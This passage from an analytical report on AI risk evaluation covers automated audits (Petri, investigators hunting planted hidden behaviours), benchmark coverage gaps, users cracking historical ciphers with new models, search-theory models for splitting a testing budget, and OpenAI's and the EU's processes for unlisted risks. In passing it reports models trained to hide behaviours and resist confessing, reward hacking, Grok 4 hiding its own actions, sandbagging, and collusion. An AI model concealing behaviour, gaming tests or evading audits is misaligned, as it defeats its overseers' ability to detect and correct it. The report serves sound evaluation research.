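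The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone, but in only 30.9% when it could also consult transcripts that Petri had produced from its standard seed instructions. Access to these transcripts raised successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 for models that deferred too much to users, but lowered them from 60 to 37 for models with an unusual concern for animal welfare. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute Petri's limits to its standard seed instructions, which were mostly about opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. They used the first version of Petri, so the instructions added in 2026 might do better.

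The best tool, which had a second model write many varied texts for the target to continue, reached 58.0%. Most of the gain came from versions that had learned their behaviour from documents about it. The gain largely disappeared in versions that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

Real audits probably do worse than this, because the investigator knew that each model had a hidden behaviour, whereas a real auditor doesn't know if there is anything to find. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by today's standards, and a stronger one might find more.

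Audits are also hard to make realistic. In one comparison, Anthropic showed a judge model an audit transcript and a real transcript from Claude Code, its programming tool, and asked which was more realistic. The judge chose the audit 4.6% of the time. When the auditor could use real instructions, tools and code, the figure rose to 32.8%, short of the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. The comparison covered only five scenarios, all about reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task as intended).

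More realistic test scenarios can make results harder to interpret. When Anthropic made its scenarios less obviously artificial, several models took fewer unrequested actions. Its researchers read the transcripts and found that some models scored better because they missed the opportunity to misbehave, which now came later and among routine material.

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri auditors different kinds of material, including a codebase, and had them test coding agents for following harmful instructions, reward hacking, and giving in to a user who wants a bad change. It concluded that the behaviour an auditor brings out can depend on what the auditor has been given. An audit that finds no problems may therefore reflect the auditor's lack of suitable material.

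People still use audits despite these weaknesses. Anthropic has run Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic later handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see its results as neutral. Anthropic also linked Petri to Bloom, another of its tools, which examines a chosen behaviour in more depth.

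### When breadth comes from convenient benchmarks

Public benchmarks are free and cover many subjects. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well six of them cover the risks that matter to European regulators. They used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to compare 194,955 benchmark questions with the 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies listed in the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act.

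More than half of the questions, 104,640, tested whether a model makes things up. Another 56,249 tested for bias. Only 31 were about offensive cyber skills and 17 about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No question tested self-replication, AI research or the ability to evade human oversight. Of the four hazards that company policies usually name, two had no questions and the other two had 48 combined. A random sample of 300 questions from this collection would have about a 7% chance of including any of those 48.

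Large totals can also be misleading. Prandi and colleagues found that 88.2% of the questions related to harmful manipulation, but nearly all of these were about bias or made-up facts. Only 642 dealt with the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Most of the total came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, where a wrong answer to an ordinary factual question counted as making something up.

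The exact counts are less certain than they look. Prandi and colleagues checked the model's sorting against experts' labels on 597 questions and found good agreement. But questions about cyberattacks or weapons were so rare, at the rate they report, that a sample of that size would probably contain none, so the check provides little evidence of how well the model recognised them. They also left out coding tests and specialist tests such as SecureBio's, which OpenAI and Anthropic use.

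The gaps are therefore in this collection of benchmarks, not in AI testing as a whole. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), published at about the same time, tested 18 models in seven risk areas, including self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. Those tests existed because someone deliberately built them. A very broad collection assembled for other purposes can still omit the hazards people worry about most.

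In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) similarly argues that a general reasoning test might not reveal that a model can help someone make a dangerous biological agent, while a test designed for that purpose would. He also finds that many safety benchmarks are immature and limited in coverage.

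To save money, Vanschoren proposes testing in two tiers. Every model would take cheap tests of general ability, manipulation and loss of control. Only models that did well, raised concern or were meant for high-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, would go on to detailed safety tests. This fits poorly with his point about biology, because a model's narrow skill in biology could go untested. Adding a few cheap questions on each named hazard to the first tier would reduce that risk.

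### The ciphers that users solved

Very large numbers of ordinary users also explore what models can do, without following a plan. In autumn 2026 they discovered that general-purpose models could solve historical ciphers that people had failed to solve for decades or centuries. Earlier that year, specialists often still broke codes with purpose-built software that didn't use AI, according to a feature carried by Hiru News.

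OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Two weeks later, the blogger prinz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* that it had solved a cipher from a well-known list of 50 unsolved ones. The following week, the historian Breen was decoding 17th-century letters with new models, as he described in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026). He thought historians working with such models could now make many advances, which they could not have done a year before.

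In the best-known case, ChatGPT-6 Astra deciphered an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours* (Tyson, 2026) reports that the model worked from a single image and a single prompt. Carter Church, the AI engineer who gave it the letter, needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). He asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a patent engineer in Japan who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to check the result. By mid-October, Tomokiyo said that people using AI had cracked most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September.

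A user first reported the skill two weeks after Astra's release, and its extent became clear after about six weeks. None of these accounts mentions an earlier formal test that had indicated it. The expert tests behind OpenAI's Critical finding were about breaking into software, a different skill. In 2025, Lu and colleagues included a cipher task in which GPT-4o was supposed to replace letters with the names of colours but used animals instead. Their broad search had therefore covered ciphers, but with a toy exercise and a much weaker model. Somebody would have had to repeat it with harder ciphers on each new model to anticipate the change.

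Ciphers suit this kind of search unusually well. Breen argues that models do best where experts have already identified the problems, the material is available in digital form, and anyone can tell whether a solution is right. A public list of unsolved ciphers meets all these conditions, since a correctly solved message usually makes sense. Tomokiyo's list also shows roughly what share of the problems were solved, which scattered reports of success would not. There is no comparable public list for ways to starve a city, and an attacker who found a way to do it would not send it to be checked.

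The discovery isn't evidence that models can break modern encryption. Church told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that older methods work on ciphers like his but take a lot of time, and that AI mostly brings persistence. A monitor could therefore ask which other protections work only because defeating them is too tedious. Removing names from a large set of records may be one such protection, if a model can work out who the people are by persistently comparing the records with other sources. The cipher case could in this way lead to a threat model, although the ciphers themselves mostly interest historians.

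### How new the findings were

| Search | Main result | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Odd successes and failures in GPT-4o | Shows that the search is possible |
| *Differences That Matter* | More errors exposed in a model that reads images | Shows that the search is possible |
| *ProbeAgent* | 536 descriptions of how agents fail | Shows that the search is possible, in finer detail |
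| Sheshadri and colleagues | Planted behaviours found in up to 58.0% of attempts | Measures how well the search works |
| Anthropic, with Petri | Whistleblowing over harmless acts; Grok 4 hiding its own actions | New instances of known kinds |
| Zhong and colleagues | A loophole in Commit0 | New instance of a known kind |
| Users, autumn 2026 | Most of the ciphers on a public list solved | New ability, but no serious hazard so far |

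None of these searches found a new kind of serious hazard, but that offers little reassurance because most of them weren't designed to find one. The task-writing studies tested what models could and couldn't do but didn't assess how much harm a success might cause. The audits did look for harm, but from starting points that researchers had chosen. Several studies also used small or old models, which were less likely to have a dangerous ability.

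The strongest practical result is the Commit0 loophole, because Zhong and colleagues found a real problem that nobody had reported and that the maintainers could fix. Finding it took less than ten minutes of reading. The cipher case is the better example of an unexpected ability, but the people who found it were free to try whatever interested them, and they found it after the model was on sale.

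Published work may also understate what broad searches have found. Developers can search their newest models before release, with far more computing power than most academic teams have. A developer that found a new way to kill thousands of people would have good reason to keep the details secret.

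## How to divide a fixed testing budget

Whether a monitor should devote every test to the named domains depends on how likely unlisted threats are, how well each kind of test works and how long the monitor has. One reason to do so is that published broad searches have yet to find a new kind of serious hazard, while tests aimed at known dangers have delayed or stopped releases.

Mathematicians have worked on similar problems since the Second World War, mostly to find submarines and screen travellers. Two of their models fit AI testing fairly well, but they can give different answers about the same threat. To illustrate both, suppose a monitor divides a model's abilities into 20 domains, four named and 16 others, and believes that exactly one of them holds a serious threat. It puts an 80% chance on the four named domains together and 20% on the other 16. Split evenly within each group, that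 is 20% for each named domain and 1.25% for each of the others.

### Repeated looks and the square-root rule

Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, asked how to find one criminal in a large population when profiling gives the probability that each person is the criminal. He had in mind checkpoints such as those at airports, which may stop the same innocent traveller repeatedly. In AI testing, each stop, or "look", would be one test in one domain. The monitor would pick a domain at random each time, keep no record of earlier looks, and always recognise the threat when it tests the right domain.

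Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that domain *i* holds the threat, and *q*ᵢ the share of looks that domain *i* gets. If the threat is in domain *i*, each look has a chance *q*ᵢ of finding it, so the search takes 1/*q*ᵢ looks on average, just as a die takes six rolls on average to show a six. The monitor doesn't know which domain it is, so it weights each of these waits by its probability and adds them up (Σ stands for the sum over all 20 domains):

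expected looks = Σ *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ.

A monitor that ignores its probabilities gives every domain 1/20 of the looks and needs 20 on average to find a threat. Looking in proportion to the probabilities, so that *q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ, is no faster on average, because every term in the sum then equals 1 and the total is still 20. The monitor now finds a threat in a named domain after 5 looks on average but needs 80 for a threat anywhere else, so the overall average is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 80 = 20. It wastes looks on likely domains that it has already checked.

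The best division lies between these two. A small increase in domain *i*'s share of the looks shortens the expected search at a rate of *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ². If that rate were higher in one domain than in another, moving looks to it would shorten the search, so at the best division the rate is the same in every domain. This requires *q*ᵢ to be proportional to the square root of *p*ᵢ, so a domain nine times as likely to hold the threat gets three times as many looks.

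In the example, a named domain is 16 times as likely as one of the others, so it gets four times as many looks. The four named domains get four looks each and the 16 others get one each, so each group gets 16 looks, half the total. The search now takes an average of 8 looks if the threat is in a named domain and 32 if it isn't, for an overall average of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 32 = 12.8 looks.

Press also allows for looks that can miss. If *s*ᵢ is the chance that a look in domain *i* reveals a threat that is there, the best share is proportional to the square root of *p*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ, so domains with weak tests get more looks. If tests never miss in the named domains but catch a threat only one time in four elsewhere, the other 16 domains should get two-thirds of the looks. Press admits that this may seem counter-intuitive, but it follows from the goal, since a monitor that must keep looking until it finds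 the threat will spend most of its time where its tests are weak.

### What a memory and a deadline change

The square-root rule assumes that the searcher can't remember what they have already tried. Graduate Descent's *Sqrt-biased sampling*, a blog post that derives the rule, illustrates it with a forgetful cook searching a cookbook for one special recipe. A cook who remembered would do better, because they could skip the recipes they had already tried.

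Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, compare 16 versions of the search, with and without memory, perfect recognition and control over the order. A searcher who controls the order and never misses should inspect everything once, starting with the most likely. In the example, the monitor tests the four named domains and then works through the rest. The average is

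0.2 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) + 0.0125 × (5 + 6 + … + 20) = 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 looks,

about a third of what the square-root rule needs.

When looks can miss, the monitor has to return to some domains. Hoogstrate and Klaassen's rule is to look next wherever *p*ᵢ(1 − *s*ᵢ)^*m*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ is largest, where *m*ᵢ is the number of looks that have already failed there. If every look has a 50% chance of success, each failure halves a domain's score. A named domain starts with a score 16 times as high as the others, so four failures bring it down to their level. Under this rule, the monitor makes 16 looks in the named domains, four in each, before looking anywhere else.

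This makes the square-root rule a poor guide for one team with good records testing one model. The rule fits better when several organizations, such as a company, a government institute and a nonprofit, test the same model without sharing results, because they resemble checkpoints that have no record of whom the others have cleared. New models also make old results less useful, which has some of the same effect as losing those results.

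Press minimises the average length of the search, which is sensible if the search can continue until it succeeds. Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objects that airport staff have to stop an attacker before the flight, so they should minimise the chance that the attacker gets through. In Meng's example, staff can check 220 of 880 travellers. The attacker gets through 15% of the time if staff check the 220 travellers most likely to be the attacker, 34% under the square-root rule, and 75% if they choose at random.

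Meng then works out what to do when there are several rounds of checks. In AI testing, a round might be a new model. Imagine that the monitor can run four tests on each model, tests domain *i* with the same probability *q*ᵢ every time, and has *L* models to test before the threat does harm. The threat escapes with probability Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ)^*L*. Meng's solution gives these shares for the example, assuming that the threat is present in every model and that a test in the right domain always reveals it:

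| Models tested before the threat does harm | Best share of tests for the 16 other domains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 10 | 62% |
| No limit | Approaches 80%, the same as testing every domain equally |

If the monitor has only one round of testing, it should test the four named domains and accept a 20% chance of missing the threat. With ten rounds, it would almost certainly catch a threat in a named domain even if it tested those domains much less in each round, so most of the remaining danger is outside them. A monitor that expects to test many models before a threat matures therefore has good reason to spread its tests across more domains.

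### Diminishing returns

The other model deals with a single budget. Bernard Koopman developed it to help the US Navy detect enemy submarines efficiently. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, describes its later uses, including the US Coast Guard's rescue-planning software.

The searcher remembers everything, and each further unit of effort in the same place finds less than the one before. Let *w* be the weight of a pool of threats, meaning their probability times their severity. Let *b* be the amount the monitor spends on that pool, and *a* the effectiveness of its tests. The spending then finds a weight of

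*w*(1 − *e*^(−*ab*)).

In the example, named threats have a weight of 0.8 and unlisted threats have a weight of 0.2, which assumes that both kinds are equally severe. Targeted testing has *a* = 1, so it finds 63% of the named weight with the first unit of money. Broad sampling has *a* = 0.25, so it finds 22% of the unlisted weight with its first unit.

Hong's earlier paper, *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023), explains the rule for dividing the budget in terms of a "rate of return". The searcher always spends the next unit where it will find the most. The rate is *wa* × *e*^(−*ab*), which starts at 0.8 for targeted testing and 0.05 for broad sampling. Targeted testing is therefore 16 times as productive at first, and its rate falls to 0.05 only after the monitor has spent ln 16 (about 2.77) units on it. A monitor with a smaller budget should do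 no broad sampling.

Beyond that point, the monitor should divide the money so that the two rates stay equal. With 5 units, it spends 3.22 on targeted testing and 1.78, or 36%, on broad sampling. The undetected weight is then 0.160. The last units of targeted testing find almost nothing, so spending all 5 on the named domains would leave 0.205 undetected, nearly all of it from unlisted threats.

The result depends heavily on how well the broad tests work. If *a* is 0.05, the broad share of a 5-unit budget drops to 12%, and even that reduces the undetected weight only from 0.205 to 0.204. The pattern changes as the budget grows:

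| Total budget | Broad share if *a* = 0.25 | Broad share if *a* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 0% | 0% |
| 5 units | 36% | 12% |
| 10 units | 58% | 54% |
| 20 units | 69% | 74% |

A weak broad test should get a smaller share of a small budget than a strong one would, but a larger share of a very large budget. Once the monitor has nearly exhausted the named domains, most of the remaining weight is outside them, and a weak test needs more of the budget to reach it. This reconciles the two models. In Press's model, the monitor searches until it finds the hazard, so domains with weak tests get tested more often. In Koopman's, the monitor has to stop when the budget runs out, so on a small budget it avoids tests that are unlikely to succeed in time. An outside tester with three weeks and one new AI model is closer to Koopman's case. A government institute planning several years of tests on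 many AI models should rely more on the results of Press and Meng.

Koopman's formula also overstates what broad sampling can find, because it implies that with a large enough budget testers will eventually find every threat, even those outside the sampling frame. If the frame covers only half of the unlisted weight, the best share of a 5-unit budget for broad sampling falls from 36% to 25%. Targeted tests have a similar limit when testers can't bring out a model's full ability.

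The formula also leaves out start-up costs. A monitor without a sampling frame or trained reviewers must pay for them before it finds anything. If they cost 1 unit of a 5-unit budget, broad sampling is still barely worthwhile, with an undetected weight of 0.196. If they cost 2 units, the monitor should spend everything on the named domains unless it can reuse the frame on later models.

### Severity, price and learning along the way

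So far we have assumed that every threat is equally severe. If an unlisted threat would do four times as much damage, perhaps because nobody has prepared for it, its weight rises to match that of the named threats, and broad coverage's share of a 5-unit budget rises from 36% to 58%. Severity has a weaker effect under the square-root rule. If delay does more harm when a threat is more severe, a domain whose threat is four times as severe gets twice as many looks.

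If broad tests cost a quarter as much, their effectiveness per unit of money, *a*, would rise from 0.25 to 1. Their share of a 5-unit budget would hardly change, but the undetected weight would fall from 0.160 to 0.066. The share of money that a monitor spends on broad sampling is therefore a poor measure of how much protection it gets.

The cost of testing also affects when to stop. In Iida (1984), a searcher pays for every hour of searching and earns a reward for finding the target. If the reward is large enough, the searcher should keep searching until they find it. In the 5-unit example, a sixth unit would at first find weight at a rate of 0.032 per unit. If preventing that much expected harm is worth more than a unit of money, the monitor should ask for a larger budget as well as dividing the present one.

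A monitor can divide the budget as it goes, using early results to guide later spending. *Fast or Slow*, a paper on searching places that take different lengths of time to inspect, points out that this is a form of the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler has to decide which of several slot machines to play next. Scoring each place and updating the scores after every look gives the best order.

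In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) tried a bandit method on 824 recorded trials of a GPT-4o-based agent handling 70 airline tasks, such as bookings and refunds. Each task had an impact score from 1 (looking something up) to 5 (an irreversible action). For each task, the method keeps a range of plausible failure rates, draws one at random, and multiplies it by the impact score. It then runs the task with the highest product. It also uses task features to predict failures in tasks it hasn't yet run.

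With only 50 trials, this method found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a tester with perfect foresight could have found, compared with 25% for splitting the trials equally. A simpler rule, which multiplied impact by the failure rate observed so far, reached 82%, so most of the gain over equal splitting came from using impact and early results. At 700 trials, equal splitting reached 81%, because there were few trials left to choose between.

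These results are less relevant to unlisted threats than they look. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury count every failure, including repeated failures of the same task, so their method benefits from repeating a task already known to fail. Someone monitoring for new hazards learns little from finding the same one ten times. The method also needs an impact score for every task before testing starts, and nobody can reliably score a danger they haven't recognised. The method would be more useful for dividing the budget among the named domains, or for following up hazards that broad sampling has already found.

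### What a finding would change

In practice, finding a threat is useful only to the extent that it changes a decision, but in both search models, the goal is simply to find one. Decision theorists call this usefulness the value of information, which is the expected result of deciding with the test minus the expected result of deciding without it.

In a simple example, releasing a dangerous model without a safeguard does 100 units of harm, and a safeguard that prevents the harm costs 5. In a named domain, the company thinks the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Without a test, it should pay for the safeguard, because 5 is less than the expected harm of 10. With a perfect test, it would need the safeguard only one time in ten, at an expected cost of 0.5, so the test is worth 4.5. In an unlisted domain, the chance of danger is 1%. Without a test, the company releases the model and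 accepts an expected harm of 1. With a perfect test, it would need the safeguard one time in a hundred, at an expected cost of 0.05, so the test is worth 0.95.

Broad tests are far from perfect, so now suppose the test catches only three dangerous models in ten, with no false alarms. In the named domain it becomes worthless, because the chance of danger after a clean result is still about 7% and the company should keep the safeguard anyway. In the unlisted domain, the same test is still worth 0.29, because an alarm would stop a release that would otherwise go ahead. A shallow test can therefore be worth more in a domain where danger is ten times less likely.

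False alarms take away most of this advantage. If the test also flags 5% of harmless models and the company pays for a safeguard every time, the value drops from 0.29 to 0.04. A cheaper follow-up, such as a day with a specialist, would preserve more of the value. The test has no value if the company would release the model whatever the result, as with the testers' warning about GPT-4o.

The same reasoning applies within the named domains. Once a company treats every new model as High in cyber operations, another test for the High level won't change its decisions, but a test for the Critical level still might. Tests that would only confirm a settled decision are the easiest to cut to fund broad sampling.

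*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replays completed benchmarks to find how many tasks a tester must run before the comparison between two agents comes out the same way as on the full set. For AppWorld, 15% of the tasks were enough. SWE-bench Verified took 90%, and for SWE-bench Lite even 95% fell short of the paper's standard. A tester can stop early on some benchmarks to save money, but no single fraction is safe for all of them. Running the cheapest tasks first can also miss important evidence.

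*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to regulation, weighing the information a test provides against the burden on the company. The article, which draws on workshops organised by the European Commission's AI Office, recommends starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are unclear or worrying. One of its examples is HonestCyberEval, which shows a model the code that contains a flaw. A failure on this test is informative only because the task is easy. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to find flaws unaided.

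Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure how informative a test is. One of their four criteria is that a test be closely tied to the risk under assessment. A random draw from outside the named domains can't meet that standard, since nobody has yet identified the risk. A regulator who applied the criterion strictly would therefore run only targeted tests.

*From More to Better* (2026) says that adding evaluations helps a team keep up with all the ways people use a product, but that each new one makes the results as a whole harder to interpret. The paper recommends giving every evaluation a clear role in some decision, though not necessarily the decision to release. Broad sampling can meet this condition if the team uses it to decide what specialists investigate next.

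Testing can also be useful because it changes how people behave. Manski (2005), in *Search Profiling with Partial Knowledge of Deterrence*, shows that police may do better to search a less crime-prone group if searches deter that group but not others. Similarly, an AI company may take more care in a neglected domain if it knows outsiders might test there. That would be a reason to choose some domains unpredictably, though there is little evidence of how strongly companies would respond.

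### When nobody knows the weight of unlisted threats

The most serious objection to using either model is that the 20% weight in these examples is invented, and nobody has a reliable figure to replace it. Hong makes a related point that Koopman's rule gives the best plan only according to the searcher's beliefs. Another plan may have a better chance of finding the target where it really is, but no method can guarantee finding the best such plan unless the searcher already knows the target's location. Hong also shows that a long enough search by Koopman's rule will succeed even if the beliefs are poor, provided that they don't rule out the target's true location. Giving unlisted threats no weight rules them out, so this guarantee would not cover them.

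In the 5-unit example, with *a* = 0.25 for broad tests and a total weight of 1, the monitor should do some broad sampling whenever the unlisted weight is above about 2.6%. The best share of the budget for broad sampling is 11% when the unlisted weight is 5%, 23% when it is 10%, 51% when it is 40%, and 58% when it is 50%. The monitor can misjudge the unlisted weight by a factor of two and still divide the budget reasonably.

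One reply to the objection is to estimate the weight from a random sample of tasks outside the named domains. Good-Turing estimates and the 3/*n* bound help, but someone still has to judge how likely each hazard is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Estimation also uses part of the budget it is meant to guide. It is most useful for ruling out extreme weights, such as 50%, over several rounds of testing.

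A more cautious monitor can plan for the worst case using only an upper bound on the unlisted weight. If it is confident only that this weight is between 5% and 50%, it plans for 50% and puts 58% of its budget into broad sampling. This guarantees an undetected weight of no more than 0.303. But if the true weight is 5%, the plan leaves 0.140 undetected, while the best plan would have left 0.055. Without any bound, planning for the worst case would put 80% of the budget into broad sampling, which few monitors could defend.

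The third option is to minimise the worst regret. Regret is the difference between the undetected weight under the chosen plan and the lowest figure that the monitor could have achieved if it had known the truth. Manski recommends first discarding every plan that is dominated, meaning that some other plan does better whatever the truth is. For weights between 5% and 50%, this eliminates any broad share below 11% or above 58%, including a share of zero. The monitor then works out the largest regret for each remaining plan and picks the plan for which it is smallest:

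| Plan for 5 units | Broad share | Undetected if the unlisted weight is 5% | If it is 20% | If it is 50% | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named domains only | 0% | 0.056 | 0.205 | 0.503 | 0.200 |
| Assume a weight of 20% | 36% | 0.070 | 0.160 | 0.340 | 0.037 |
| Minimise the worst regret | 40% | 0.078 | 0.161 | 0.327 | 0.024 |
| Plan for the worst case | 58% | 0.140 | 0.194 | 0.303 | 0.085 |
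| Best possible with hindsight | Varies | 0.055 | 0.160 | 0.303 | 0 |

Minimising regret is the most sensible of the three replies for a monitor that can agree on a range for the weight but not on a single number. The 40% plan is almost as good as the best plan if the weight is 20%, and it never does very badly within the range. The split still depends on the range, which is a judgement. If the monitor allowed any weight from 0% to 100%, minimising regret would mean putting about 64% of the money into broad sampling.

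Uncertainty about how well the tests work can matter more. If *a* for broad sampling is really 0.05 and the unlisted weight is 20%, the 40% plan leaves 0.221 undetected, more than the 0.205 left by testing only the named domains. A trial with planted hazards would partly measure how well the tests work, and the monitor should run one before committing a large share of its budget.

Experts may also disagree about the weight. The usual approach is to average their probabilities and make one plan. Hong instead considers making a plan for each expert and averaging the plans, and gives examples in which this finds the target more often. In his two-location example, averaging the plans does better because it puts more effort where the target happens to be. It would have done worse if the target had been in the other location. The example is a reason not to treat an average opinion as the truth,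 but it doesn't show that either method is better in general.

Finally, the weights may shift in response to the plan. Dambreville and Le Cadre (2001), in *Distribution of continuous search effort for the detection of a target*, note that Koopman's approach starts from fixed probabilities and so leaves out a target that reacts to the search. They treat the problem as a game against an opponent. People who want to misuse AI may likewise turn to domains where companies have no tests or safeguards, which would increase the weight on unlisted domains as targeted testing improves. This argument for breadth applies mainly to misuse, because accidents don't involve anyone looking for untested domains.

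### Which facts favour concentration and which favour breadth

| Fact | Favours concentration | Favours breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | One short test of one model | Many rounds before a threat does harm |
| Records | Testers share results and build on them | Testers work separately, or results go out of date |
| Budget | Small | Large enough that more targeted tests find little |
| Broad tests | Rarely reveal a hazard, or need a costly new frame | Often reveal one, with a frame that is ready to use |
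| Unlisted threats | Very low weight | Substantial weight, or a wide range of plausible weights |
| Effect of a finding | Only results in named domains can change a decision | Someone can act on a surprise, and decisions in named domains are settled |
| People who misuse AI | Can't easily switch domains | Move to domains that nobody tests |

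## What company policies and laws require beyond the named domains

A company needs someone to do the work, a method, a budget and a reporting date to search for threats outside the named domains. A promise to search without these details is hard to keep and even harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI once made a fairly detailed promise to look for unlisted threats.

### OpenAI's search for "unknown unknowns"

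In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) planned to "go deep" in its four categories, testing for the worst cases, while keeping a broad view of everything else. It also promised a continuous process for finding and tracking kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody yet knew about, which it called "unknown unknowns".

The framework gave this job to the Preparedness team, which also ran the tests in the four categories. The team would follow outside research and watch how people misused OpenAI's models. If it noticed a new kind of risk, it would propose changing the framework, with draft wording and the evidence for and against. The proposal would go into a monthly report to the company's leaders, its board and an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group. The panel would assess the proposal, the leaders would decide, and the board could overrule them. If a danger was developing quickly,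 the team could ask for an urgent review.

This process made clear how a finding would lead to a decision, but its methods of searching for threats were weak. Reading research finds threats that others have already described, and watching for misuse finds those that people are already acting on, usually after a model's release. Neither involves giving a new model unfamiliar tasks to see what it can do, and OpenAI set no budget for the process. It would also have been poorly suited to catching GPT-4o's flattery, because the users weren't misusing the model.

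OpenAI dropped the process from the April 2025 version. It said it would instead use its own research and outside advice to decide which risks to track, and would review its Tracked Categories periodically or when it learned something significant. The new Research Categories didn't replace the process, because they cover threats that somebody has already identified. OpenAI announced the change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, promising "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

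One commentator welcomed the removal of the process, writing in a footnote to the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the process "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it". The post gives no evidence for this, though the commentator also accuses OpenAI of ignoring promises to test specially trained versions of its models and to let outsiders audit its results.

OpenAI's publications are consistent with the accusation. The team should have written about 16 monthly reports before the new version appeared, but these were internal. All three Tracked Categories in the new version come from the 2023 list. Sandbagging, which joined the lower tier, may have been added because of that process, but it mainly makes test results misleading rather than creating a new route to harm.

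If OpenAI did ignore the process, that is a reason to make such promises enforceable, but it doesn't show that the idea was senseless. OpenAI couldn't have set a High or Critical level for a risk it hadn't identified, but it could have given people time to look for unidentified risks.

Mowshowitz, by contrast, objects to the removal. He says that OpenAI's new method is to revise the framework once an unknown threat becomes known, which defeats the purpose. He had earlier rated GPT-4 Turbo, a late-2023 model, on a scale from 1 (Low) to 4 (Critical). His score for unknown unknowns was about 2.2, the highest of the five he gave, just ahead of 2.1 for cybersecurity. A monitor can therefore include unlisted threats in an overall judgement, but such a score is little more than a guess unless somebody has searched for those threats.

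Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. By that month, the team's duty to look for unknown threats had been missing from the framework for more than a year.

### How the EU's code of practice identifies risks

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the Act (CSET, 2025). A company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. OpenAI,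 Google, Anthropic and Mistral supported the code when it appeared, while Meta said it would not sign.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

Signatories must then look for other risks. They begin by listing risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples go well beyond the usual hazards and include major accidents, economic security, the environment, public mental health and the concentration of power. Emotional reliance on a chatbot, which OpenAI never made a Tracked Category, would at least belong on this first list.

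The company also has to consider what it knows about the model and similar ones, including incidents, near misses and evidence from monitoring after release. The code lists many possible sources of risk, such as the ability to control physical systems or a tendency to collude with other AI systems.

Suppose a company applies this process to the earlier example of a model that can plan an attack on a city's food supply. The code's examples include risks to critical sectors, so someone might add food distribution to the list. The company would then ask whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, would significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale. If so, it would have to treat the threat much as it would a cyberattack, even though no company policy names it. It would have to write scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide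 before release whether the risk was acceptable.

The code is also more flexible than OpenAI's five criteria about risks that are hard to measure. Signatories must set measurable levels for the four specified risks, but for any other risk they can use a different standard of acceptability if measurable levels don't suit it. A company therefore can't leave a risk off its list just because nobody has built a good test for it.

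The weakness of this process is that somebody still has to think of food distribution, or evidence of the danger has to turn up in some other way. The process doesn't require the company to test the model on a wide sample of tasks and look for unexpected dangers.

### Open-ended testing, one risk at a time

Measure 3.2 of the code requires open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviours, the limits of a model's abilities and unintended emergent properties. But this requirement applies separately to each systemic risk the company has already identified, and the testing is meant to improve its understanding of that risk. People testing for cyber offence can follow a hint from one kind of attack to another, but they have no reason to ask the model to reroute supermarket deliveries unless the company has already identified risks to the food supply.

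The AI Act is broader than the code here. In CSET's summary, the Act requires companies to evaluate models both to identify systemic risks and to reduce them. Under the code, companies mostly identify the risks first and then evaluate the model for each one. They can still add a risk that surprises them, but only after someone has come across it. What a company learns about a model counts as evidence when it next identifies risks, and light tests and monitoring after release can also lead it to widen its assessment.

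The code's rules on resources have the same limit, because the resources are for studying identified risks. The rules call for adequate staff, computing and engineering support, and give 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. By comparison, SecureBio had about 15 working days between receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. The suggested qualifications for testers, such as a relevant doctorate or three years of work in a directly relevant field, are also hard to apply when nobody knows which field the danger will come from.

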